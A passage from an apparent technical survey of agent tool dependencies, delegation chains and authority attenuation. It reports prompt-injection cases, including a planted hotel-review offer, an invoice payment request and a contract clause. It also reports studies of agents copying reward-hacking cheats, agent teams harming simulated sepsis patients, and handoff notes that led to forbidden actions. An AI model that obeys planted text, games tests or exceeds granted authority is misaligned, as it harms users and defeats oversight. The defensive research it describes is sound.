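where N is the number of candidate tools and δ the accepted probability of a wrong decision. With one tool and δ at 5 per cent, the allowance is about 0.24 for 32 probes and 0.06 for 512. If several tools claim to be the right one, ProbeID picks the closest match, and refuses to choose if the two closest are nearly tied.

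The method can miss changes that affect few inputs because it allows an average difference of up to 0.24. If an operator changes a tool's answers for one input in twenty, a random set of 32 probes has about an 81 per cent chance of including at least one affected input, but the average difference would usually be far below 0.24, so the tool would pass. Even with the full set of probes, the check missed changes of this size on 14 of 22 local tools.

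The test is more sensitive if any difference between answers counts as a complete mismatch. With this comparison, random sets of 64 probes caught every replacement that the stored probes could detect, while the original measure needed 512. The stricter comparison works poorly for tools whose answers naturally vary, as they did for 16 of the 59 real tools that Chen and colleagues monitored.

They also tested whether the check protects an agent while it does tasks. They chose 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that use MCP tools, and replaced the servers with copies that had the same descriptions but returned altered answers. To identify the wrong answers, they also sent every call to the original server.

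| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned a wrong answer | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks with at least one wrong answer | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | – | 102 |

All the remaining wrong answers came from two tools. One kept data between calls, and the probes asked about data they had never created. The other had a schema that allowed only seven different probes, none of which revealed the change. More probes would not have helped with either tool. The benchmark scored every task as a success, with or without the check, so the task scores did not reveal that the agent was working with wrong answers.

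Whether a refusal is a false alarm depends on whether the owner wants to detect every change or only malicious ones. ProbeID refused none of the 269 checks it ran on unchanged servers, but it can't distinguish a malicious change from a useful one. Chen and colleagues tested a more sensitive version on updates that legitimately changed a tool's answers, and it refused all of them. After each such update, somebody has to approve the tool again and record new responses.

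Real tools change often enough for this to matter. Over eleven weeks, 7 of the 59 tools gave responses that differed from the recorded ones by more than normal variation, even though their versions were pinned. Three were weather tools with updated content. Another, which recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, gave completely different answers by the 55th day. The other three changed the wording of their error messages after a reinstall brought in a new version of an underlying package. Help Net Security reported the same kind of drift on Corelight's workstation. None of the seven changes appeared malicious.

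A full ProbeID check also makes up to 512 calls per tool, which can take minutes on a slow remote server. These calls run the tool and can have side effects, so an owner can safely probe only tools that read data or run in an isolated copy. The travel agent's payment service, for example, would need a test version that moves no money. ProbeID compares only responses, so it would not detect a tool that gives correct answers while secretly copying the user's data elsewhere.

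### Servers on the publisher's own machines

Testing a tool by calling it matters most when the user can't inspect its code. In November 2026, Ox Security published an analysis of 542,207 software components, including packages, MCP servers and agent skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company found that 67 per cent of MCP servers ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled, so outsiders couldn't verify what code they were running. Ox Security could identify the owner of the source code for only 70 per cent of MCP servers, compared with 93 per cent of npm packages.

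Ox Security sells security products, and it is unclear from the article whether the 67 per cent refers to all MCP servers or only to those the company had flagged as suspicious. This matters because suspicious servers may be more likely to run on their publishers' machines. In the registry census, 35.9 per cent of version records listed a remote address, but this is a different measurement because some servers offer both a remote address and a package to install.

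The article also reports that 82 per cent of servers, presumably of the malicious ones, were already malicious in the first version that Ox Security observed. Comparing versions is useless for these servers because no clean version exists. ProbeID would record the malicious tool's responses as correct and then find no change. Checks for drift can protect an owner only if the approved version was safe.

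### Pinning or asking again

An owner who pins a local server has nothing new to approve until the next update, but the pinned code becomes outdated, as it did on Corelight's frozen servers. For a remote server, the owner can pin only the definition, compare it with the server's current one, and decide what to do when they differ.

Ameur and colleagues warn that asking a person every time may lead people to approve without reading, even at 645 questions in 21 months. Few users would run all 39 packages, but the questions are unevenly spread, and 605 of them came from popular third-party servers. One server for automating mobile phones added two file-path arguments to 37 of its tools. An owner who gets 37 similar questions about one server will probably consider the last less carefully than the first.

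Kim and Kang tried to reduce the questions by checking what an update would do to each waiting call. They analysed the source code of the two versions in advance and let a call move to the new version only if its effects stayed within what the user had approved. They tested this on six calls to GitHub-style tools, three of which would have made something public under the other version. Their method completed the three safe calls and blocked the three unsafe ones. Pinning the exact version stopped all six, and approving the whole release let all six through. The test was very small, and the method needs source code, which the operators of many remote servers do not publish.

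*ToolContractGate* computes hashes when the program starts, so it can miss a change until the next restart. Repeating the check before every call would catch changes sooner but slow each call, and the tool could still change between the check and the call. *ToolContractGate* suggests that operators publish each version as a copy that nobody can edit, and that harnesses switch the approved contract, its hash and its schema together. For a server on somebody else's machine, this works only if the operator cooperates.

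## What delegation to other agents adds and loses

An owner can keep a copy of a remote tool's schema and compare it with the current one. With a remote agent, the owner has much less to compare, because the agent accepts requests in ordinary language and chooses its own tools. An agent that delegates one subtask can therefore add many dependencies to a run while its own record lists only one.

### One subtask, down and back

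Suppose the travel agent (the parent) asks a hotel agent for a room near the conference venue in Lisbon. If the hotel agent is a sub-agent in the same harness, the subtask goes through four steps.

1. The parent's model writes a brief, such as "find a room within walking distance of the venue for three nights".
2. The harness gives the sub-agent its tools. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a Claude Code sub-agent inherits all the parent's tools unless its definition lists particular ones. In many systems it also reuses the parent's credentials.
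3. The sub-agent adds dependencies of its own, such as another MCP server, further sub-agents or skills that its definition does not list.
4. The sub-agent sends back its final message. Its intermediate tool calls and their results stay in its own context, as Anthropic explains.

*RobotUse* (2026), which describes agents that control robots, expresses the last step as

H′ = H ⊕ (g, ρ(h))

where H is the parent's history before the subtask and H′ the history after it, g is the subtask, h is the sub-agent's own history, ρ(h) is the report on it, and ⊕ means "add to the end". The parent's history never includes h, so the parent learns of a dependency only if the report mentions it.

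The hotel agent might query two room-rate services, read a review site and ask a map agent for walking distances, then return the name of a hotel, a price and a walking time. The parent's conversation would contain those three facts but no record of the four dependencies behind them. The map agent's own tools would be two delegations away from the parent.

A better brief helps to some extent. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises users to state the exact question, the files and tools the sub-agent may use, the answer format, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. A brief could also ask for a list of sources, but the sub-agent's model writes that list and may leave something out, so a reliable account has to come from the harness's records.

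A sub-agent's name and definition can also mislead. If two definition files in one directory declare the same name, Claude Code loads only one of them, and Anthropic doesn't document how it chooses. According to the handbook, Claude Code also silently ignores misspelled fields. Misspelling the `tools` field would presumably give the sub-agent every tool the parent has.

The answer that a delegated agent returns can also cause a problem. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank whose advisory and trading agents must not share certain information. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. The trading agent's answer may contain related trading information, which the advisory agent would then hold together with the restricted data. Neither agent broke a rule by itself, so checking each one separately would find nothing wrong.

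### What an agent card declares

If another company runs the hotel agent, the two agents need a common way to communicate. Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this in April 2025. Version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). In August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

Under A2A, each agent publishes an agent card, a machine-readable description of itself, usually at a fixed path on its website. The travel agent reads another agent's card, sends that agent a message, and normally gets back a task with an ID. It can track the task through states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed", and collect the result. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents the fields of the current card.

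| Part of the card | What it contains | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description, version | Text that the operator writes | Yes |
| Interfaces | Web addresses, and the connection method and protocol version for each | Yes |
| Capabilities | Whether the agent can stream updates or send notifications, and any extensions | Yes |
| Input and output formats | For example, plain text or images | Yes |
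| Skills | An ID, name, description and tags for each kind of task | Yes |
| Provider | The organisation and its website | No |
| Security | How callers prove who they are | No |
| Signatures | Cryptographic signatures of the card | No |

A "skill" on an agent card is only a description of something the agent can do, such as finding hotels. It is not a folder of instructions like the agent skills discussed earlier.

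The card has no field for the agent's model, instructions, tools, MCP servers, packages or sub-agents. So the hotel agent's card would not show the room-rate service, even though every answer depends on it. A signature lets a caller check that nobody has altered the card since the operator signed it, but it does not cover the program behind the card. The operator also chooses the version number, and could replace every tool without changing that number.

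An operator could declare more in an extension, which is identified by a web address and can hold any parameters, but the protocol does not require this. An agent may also offer an extended card to callers who have identified themselves, but that card has the same fields.

The omission is deliberate. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes "Opaque Execution" among its guiding principles, which means agents can work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". A hotel company can therefore offer its agent to competitors' customers without exposing its systems, and can improve its tools without breaking anyone else's software. But the caller cannot inventory the agent's dependencies beyond what its card lists.

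Replacing a local agent with a remote one can also be very easy. Microsoft (2026) says that developers who use its agent framework can switch to a remote A2A agent without changing the calling code. After the switch, an owner who could read the old agent's definition can read only the new agent's card.

Ghumare notes that other agents read the skill descriptions on an agent's card when they decide where to send work, which makes the card's examples closer to product copy than to documentation. Wang found in experiments that praise in a tool's description can change which tool a model chooses, and praise on an agent card may well have the same effect.

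### How quickly the number of agents grows

If each agent delegates to b others, and this continues for d levels, the total number of agents is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d

If each agent delegates to three sub-agents, down to three levels below the first agent, the total number of agents N is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40. With five tools per agent, there are up to 200 links between agents and tools.

| Levels of delegation | Agents | Agent-tool links |
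|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 13 | 65 |
| 3 | 40 | 200 |
| 5 | 364 | 1,820 |

The top agent declares five tools and three agents. Its declaration covers only 5 of the 200 links, and 135 of the others belong to the 27 agents at the bottom. The number of different tools could be anywhere from 5, if all sub-agents inherit their parent's tools, to 200. The top agent's declaration is not enough to determine the number.

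Product limits keep many real systems well below these numbers. Under the default limits, OpenAI's Codex would reach four agents in this example and Claude Code all 40, though not all at once. When Anthropic first allowed nesting in June 2026, the limit was five levels, according to claudefa.st, a blog about Claude Code. A harness can apply such a limit only to the agents it starts. If one of them calls a remote agent through A2A, that agent's operator decides how much further the work can be delegated, and the card has no field for this either.

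Many companies may not know how their own agents delegate tasks. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly says most teams with several cooperating agents have not documented which agents call which others, but it cites no survey to support this.

### What a handoff leaves out

Each level of delegation also adds a summary, which can leave out something the next agent needs. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models can build AI agents, gives an example. A coordinating agent delegated coding work to a sub-agent in two pieces of free text, a task and its context. The sub-agent had to write a program that would review a contract supplied in a field named `file_data`. Neither text included that name, so the sub-agent guessed others and the finished program never read the contract.

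A handoff can also mention a rule but weaken it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented office tasks, such as sending a document that still needed security approval. A reviewing model with all the facts correctly identified the missing approval. Another model then wrote a handoff note, and a third chose an action from the note without seeing the original policy. When the note passed on the requirement in full, the third model never took a forbidden action. Notes that deferred the matter to someone else weakened the requirement in 76.7 per cent of cases and led to forbidden actions in 60.8 per cent. Repeated summarising weakened the requirement in 97.2 per cent of notes and led to forbidden actions in 31.9 per cent.

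The experiment shows that an approval rule in one agent's registration might not constrain another agent that works from a summary. The percentages do not measure how often deployed agents make this mistake, because Sun and colleagues wrote conditions that put pressure on the requirement and told the third model to treat a mere caveat as no obstacle.

Sun and colleagues restored the missing information in one set of damaged notes by adding four facts: that the agent must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2 per cent to zero. The instruction to stop mattered most, since omitting it raised the rate to 7 per cent, while omitting any one of the other three left it at zero. Telling the third model to check its authorisation also cut forbidden actions, to 1.6 per cent. But the notes stayed damaged, so another agent that read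 them later would have the same problem.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tracked what happened over several handoffs to rules that agents had worked out for themselves. It found that most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries, and that writing each summary from the original record removed this loss. A parent can instead give the sub-agent its entire conversation, but this can pass on conclusions that the parent has since abandoned. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) found that sharing the entire conversation made some smaller models perform worse.

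### When nobody checks the whole

A team of agents can behave less safely than one agent using the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on two programming tasks and ten consulting tasks, with five Claude models. Each programming team had a manager and eight programmers, and the researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

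In one task, the agents built a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which averages at least $1,080 per patient across the group. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between them.

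With some models, teams caught far fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the other programming task, building a news recommender that balanced page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An owner therefore cannot predict a team's behavior from tests of the model alone, or from the team's results on a different task.

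Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had a model read the agents' transcripts and record whether anyone had tested the whole program on real data, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, they then compared runs with and without adjusting for these three behaviours. Before the adjustment, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on average across the models. Afterwards the difference was 3.9 points, so the three behaviours account for

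(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 = 84 per cent

of it. This is a statistical association, because the researchers did not control which runs included a test or a fix. The evidence was also weaker for the recommender, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The researchers tried several remedies:

- Code review did not reliably close the gap, whether separate reviewers, the other programmers or the manager did it. Asking the reviewers to concentrate on safety did not change this.
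- A group chat helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on the sepsis task, but was unreliable overall.
- A safety lead, one programmer with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file, worked on the sepsis task with three models and unevenly with the other two.
- A safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, gave a modest and inconsistent improvement. It seems to have made the programmers more cautious without making them test more.
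- The lead and the document together were the most reliable remedy. They brought teams back to the single-agent range on the sepsis task with every model, and close to it on the recommender with every model except Opus 4.6.

A similar combination also worked best on the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on those tasks. All the models came from one company, so models from other companies may respond differently.

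The ordinary team and the team with a safety lead had the same nine agents, model and tools, and differed only in their instructions, so a bill of materials would be the same for both. The successful remedy also required one agent to have access to every agent's files, so an owner who restricts each sub-agent to its own part of the work may need to make an exception.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

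An agent's behavior can also depend on other agents' earlier work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming task in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and allowed them to stop and report the problem.

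In most experiments, agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and could open a file of code that their teammates had submitted. When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". When an AI reviewer judged each submission, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw these cheats copied the approach.

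Vaid also tested networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Some remedies worked much better than others.

| Remedy | Agents that cheated without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| One warning in the team chat, cheat unlabeled | 64% | 21% |
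| Two warnings in the team chat, cheat unlabeled | 76% | 2.5% |
| Warnings across a network of 256 agents | 30% | 12% |
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note from an honest agent in the shared file, cheat accepted | 96% | 93% |

After one warning, 82 per cent of agents cheated if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20 per cent if the cheat had no label. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.

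A third of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, so other agents were not the only cause. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The behaviour also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, though Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks involved programming, so the results do not show how often cheating starts or spreads in deployed teams.

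A teammate's submission meets the definition of a dependency because its content changed what other agents did. A registration might list the shared file, but it cannot list submissions that do not exist yet.

### Verification and liability along the chain

A parent agent that can't see everything its sub-agents use might at least require somebody to answer for the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for this. It defines delegation as transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task, and it calls for every handoff to make explicit the authority and responsibility being transferred.

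Under a proposed rule called "contract-first decomposition", an agent may delegate a task only if it can check the outcome precisely. If checking a subtask would be too subjective or take too many resources, the agent divides it again until each piece fits an available method, such as a formal proof or an automated test. The two sides then agree on a contract that sets out the requirements, how to verify them and the penalties for a breach. The contract also protects the agent doing the work, for example with compensation if the delegator cancels.

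An agent that accepts a task may delegate parts of it, so the same terms can apply at each link. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B checks C's work against their contract and A checks B's. If C makes a mistake, B is liable to A and can make a claim against C. Verification and liability pass up the chain even if A doesn't know about C. Tomašev and colleagues also want the delegator to find out which further delegations are under way before it chooses an agent. That would require more information than an agent card provides.

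They warn against long chains in which each agent passes on any request that breaks no explicit rule, because a small misunderstanding at the top can spread to every agent below. Agents should sometimes question a request or ask a person to confirm it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose the framework but do not test it on working agents. The experiments by Srinivasan and Vaid were not designed to test it, but they bear on parts of it. The success of the safety lead supports assigning responsibility explicitly. The failure of code review shows that every piece can pass its check while the complete system harms patients, so the top agent would need a separate test of the whole. Vaid's agents cheated in ways that passed automated tests, which are one of the methods the framework relies on. Even with a perfect chain of liability, A would know who must pay for a failure but not whether C had used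 a flawed package.

### When delegation is worth it

Delegation mainly helps by keeping the parent's context short. According to OpenAI, a session can become less reliable as logs and notes accumulate. In *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, Anthropic recommends sub-agents for side tasks that do not need the full project context, such as finding out how an existing service handles logins. *Hermes* (2026) applies this principle to difficult reasoning problems. Its sub-agents see only their assigned task and return short reports, so the parent can work through several rounds without exceeding its context limit.

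These are reasons to expect an improvement, but two earlier studies that Srinivasan and colleagues cite come closer to measuring one. Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents were more effective than individual agents, though less aligned. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that teams exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did. Teams also cost more, because each sub-agent makes its own calls to models and tools. OpenAI says such workflows use more tokens than comparable runs with one agent.

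Missing context caused the error in *AppSci-Bench*, but it can also protect an agent from earlier mistakes. In Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated, close to the 32 per cent among agents that had started with an empty record.

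Delegation can even reduce what an agent can reach. Claude Code's built-in Explore sub-agent searches files but has no tools for writing or editing them. A malicious instruction it reads therefore can't make it use such tools, although its report might still pass the instruction to the parent.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents should do short, low-risk and predictable tasks themselves, because writing and checking a contract may take more effort than the task is worth. They also recommend stricter limits on irreversible actions. In the travel example, the room search suits delegation because the brief is short and the parent can check the price and location before booking. The payment suits it much less, because the money may already be gone when the parent reads the sub-agent's summary.

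## Limiting authority along a delegation chain

The hotel agent may pass work to a map agent that the travel agent's owner has never heard of and that the hotel agent's card will not list. The owner can still limit what the map agent can do. Each agent gets only the permissions its subtask needs, and a program outside the model checks them at every step. The map agent can then look up an address but do nothing else with the user's accounts, whoever runs it.

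Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue for limiting the resources an agent can access, because nobody can list every operation it may perform. For example, they would allow an agent to edit proposals but not budgets.

With such a limit, the map agent can no longer spend the user's money or read the user's mail. It is still an unlisted dependency, and it can still return a wrong walking time.

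### The subset rule

A principal is a person, agent or service that can hold authority. The delegation chain is the sequence of principals from the user through each agent to the tool that finally acts. Attenuation is the rule that each step may pass on the same authority or less, never more. If A₀ is the set of actions that the user allows and Aₙ is the set that the nth agent receives, attenuation requires

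Aₙ ⊆ … ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

The last agent therefore cannot exceed what the user granted, however long the chain is.

A practical system has to define what an action consists of. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) defines a grant by six properties: its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data the holder may move, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and how many further delegations may follow. An agent can create a child grant only if the child's purpose falls within that of the agent's own grant and the child's data, operations and destinations are subsets of that grant's. The child must also allow fewer further delegations, so every chain must end.

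Suppose the travel agent works under these rules, with a spending limit added.

| | User to travel agent | Travel agent to hotel agent | Hotel agent to map agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | `trip` | `trip/hotel` | `trip/hotel/map` |
| Data | Name, dates, venue address, card | Name, dates, venue address | Venue address |
| Operations | Search, send, pay, delegate | Search, send, delegate | Search |
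| Destinations | Airline, hotel chain, map service, user | Hotel chain, map service | Map service |
| Spending limit | €1,500 | €0 | €0 |
| Further delegations | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each column fits inside the one to its left. Now suppose the hotel agent reads a review page where someone has planted an offer: send the guest's name and dates to `deals.example` and get a discount. The model falls for it and asks to create a helper agent that may contact that address. The program that issues grants compares the two sets of destinations:

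{hotel chain, `deals.example`} ⊄ {hotel chain, map service}

It refuses, and the helper never receives a grant. The hotel agent cannot send the data itself either, because the address is outside its own grant. No model takes part in the decision, so the wording of the offer makes no difference.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) computes a child agent's authority instead of checking a request for it. The child gets the intersection of its parent's authority and the authority defined for its role, so an overly broad role cannot give the child more authority than its parent has. Muruaga proves that an agent's reach cannot grow from one step to the next, provided that each child also inherits the record of what the chain has already used.

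A grant of this kind is stored outside the text that models write, so, unlike an approval rule, it can't get lost when a model summarizes that text. But if it names a tool and the tool's operator later widens the argument schema, the grant can widen without anyone editing it.

### How the chain travels

A program usually proves its authority with a token, a piece of data that it sends with each request. Under OAuth, the standard behind prompts to let an app read your calendar, a token carries scopes such as `files.read`. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that a scope like this does not specify the task, the permitted recipients or when the task ends.

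An extension called token exchange lets an agent trade its token for a new one to use at the next step. The new token can record who is acting for whom, in nested actor claims:

`{"sub": "ana", "act": {"sub": "hotel-agent", "act": {"sub": "travel-agent"}}}`

Here Ana is the user, the hotel agent is acting now, and the travel agent acted before it. A hotel's server could read the whole chain from this token. Muruaga notes that recording a chain does not narrow the authority passed along it. The server that issues the new token may reduce its scope, but the standard does not require it to do so at each step.

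Capability tokens let each agent in a chain narrow the authority it passes on. A capability is an unforgeable object that grants a specific permission. Two existing token formats, macaroons and Biscuit, let any holder add a condition that later holders can't remove. The hotel agent could add "map service only" to its token and pass it on without contacting the issuer.

The subset rule works well for permissions but poorly for anything that runs out, as *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains. If an agent has €600 left and gives each of two helpers a token with a limit of €600, both tokens obey the rule, but together they allow €1,200, so something has to keep a running balance. The Agent Identity Protocol, a proposed token format for agents, passes a dollar ceiling down the chain but leaves tracking the total spent to the program that runs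 the agents.

Designs also differ in how much work a verifier must do. According to *InterSAGE* (2026), tokens in the Agent Identity Protocol carry rules that each verifier re-evaluates with a rules engine. InterSAGE's own design signs the limits when it issues the credential, so checking a later step takes only a signature check and a set intersection.

Revocation, like spending, needs an up-to-date record. A signature shows that somebody issued a token, but the user may have cancelled the task since. DelegateGuard marks a revoked grant and every grant below it, and it refuses an action if any grant further up the chain is inactive. Without these checks, a hotel agent that takes jobs from a queue might book a room after the user had cancelled the trip. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use. A security problem at one agent could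 then limit what the agents below it may do before anyone revokes their credentials.

### Checking from the last agent back to the root

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines these pieces for agents that use MCP. The model proposes a tool call and declares a purpose for it. A policy engine outside the model either refuses or issues a signed token for that kind of call, and a gateway checks the token before passing the call to the server. In the banking policy, for example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, and the agent must already hold a token for reading the balance.

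An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session. If a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls left, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations, the child's values must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The action and resource stay the same, so a parent limits the kind of work its helper can do by choosing which tokens to pass on.

When the last agent in a chain presents its token, AgentCap works upwards from there:

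1. It checks the signature on the last delegation. The delegating agent signed every field, so any later alteration shows.
2. It compares the child's limits with a snapshot of the parent's limits, taken at the time of the delegation.
3. It checks that nobody has revoked this step.
4. It moves up one step and repeats these checks until it reaches the token at the root of the chain.
5. It checks the root token's signature against the policy engine's key.

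The gateway also confirms that the token has not expired or run out of calls, that it was presented by the agent named in it, and that the requested action and resource match the token. It repeats every check on each call, so revoking one link stops the next call. Checking a chain of three delegations took a median of 151 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent.

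| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Loss in completed tasks when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

These results mostly concern the check on each call, and there is less evidence on delegation. In small prepared scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Suresh and Gao ran each benchmark condition once, with policies they had written by hand in advance. They leave delegation between separately run agents, such as a travel agent calling another company's hotel agent, to future work.

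### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a component that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988. Agents make it much easier to cause, because the misleading request can be a sentence in a document.

Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains planted text asking for a payment, and the agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without saying that the user allowed only reading. The finance agent holds a valid credential for payments, so the payment service accepts the request. The service can confirm which agent is calling but cannot detect that the instruction came from an email whose writer had no authority to make payments.

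Attenuation stops this attack, since a child of a read-only grant cannot authorize payments. It does not help if the user asked the agent to pay the invoices, because then the agent legitimately holds the authority the attacker wants to use. In that case, AgentCap tracks where sensitive arguments come from and refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted content. This rule can also block legitimate invoice payments, because the account number is normally in the invoice itself, so whoever writes the policy has to decide which fields to trust.

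Permitted actions can be harmful in combination, such as reading confidential data and then emailing an outsider, so Muruaga adds a list of forbidden combinations to each grant. When a parent delegates, the child gets the union of both lists, so restrictions accumulate down the chain. With a complete list, the system blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks in InjecAgent, but with one pair missing, 39.9 per cent of them succeeded. Of the attacks that needed only one permitted action, 60.4 per cent still succeeded.

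### What current systems lack

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and ask whether the agent is still limited to what somebody delegated to it. From this they derive eight requirements for such systems, and use the specifications of nine existing standards to judge how far each meets them.

| Requirement | Standards that can fully provide it |
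|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a human's grant | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Narrowing at each delegation | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Tokens that work only for the program they were issued to | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Short-lived credentials | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP authorisation |
| Automatic replacement of keys | SPIFFE |
| Revocation that takes effect promptly | None |
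| Complete log that shows tampering | None |
| Decisions made outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity, and mutual TLS and DPoP tie a token to a key that its holder must have. But Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard profile that combines narrowed authority, binding to the sub-agent, short lifetimes and outside enforcement at each delegation.

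Dantuluri and Sundi also examined four widely used products. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which are frameworks for building agents, met none of the eight requirements by default. MCP's authorisation rules met some in part. For instance, they restrict each token to one server, but they do not narrow authority between agents. The evidence varies in strength because Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and only read the specification for MCP. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and developers can add their own checks.

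Dantuluri and Sundi then wrote a broker of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools and issues a narrower token at each delegation. It resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens. They also simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent holding its parent's broad credential could reach all 8,100 actions, while one behind the broker could reach an average of 1.5.

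The figure of 1.5 mostly follows from the design, since the sub-agent could reach exactly what its subtask included. It does show that this number stays the same as a company adds tools, whereas the reach of a shared credential grows with each one. An attacker with a stolen token still got in if they could impersonate the victim's program. Dantuluri and Sundi did not connect the broker to the frameworks or run it with a live model. Their company, VotalAI, sells a product in this area, and they have not released the broker's code.

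Many deployed servers don't use the existing standards. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a measurement by Zhou and colleagues, who found that over 40 per cent of 7,973 live remote MCP servers offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

### DelegateGuard against other defences

DelegateGuard checks every tool call, message to another agent, write to shared memory and new delegation against the grant. Tran-Truong and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a confidential contract summarised. The main agent delegates the formatting to a worker, and a planted clause instructs the worker to send the contract's restrictive terms to an outside address. The worker's grant allows only a reply to the user, so the monitor blocks the transmission and lets the summary through.

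DelegateGuard's basic test covered five office workflows with 45 attacks. It blocked all of the attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. According to the paper, any correct implementation would do the same, because each attack named something outside the grant. The check is necessary because two small open models proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases.

A harder test compared five treatments against 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the granted authority. The static allowlist permits any action whose destination is on the workflow's list. Label-flow control tracks which kinds of data may go to which destinations, but not who holds the authority or whether it is still valid. The output monitor blocks any message containing the secret. Another ten cases tested whether an agent could act after its task was cancelled, or send the wrong kind of data to a permitted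 destination.

| Treatment | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate actions blocked, of 5 | Unauthorised actions carried out, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| Static allowlist | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Label-flow control | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Output monitor | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 |

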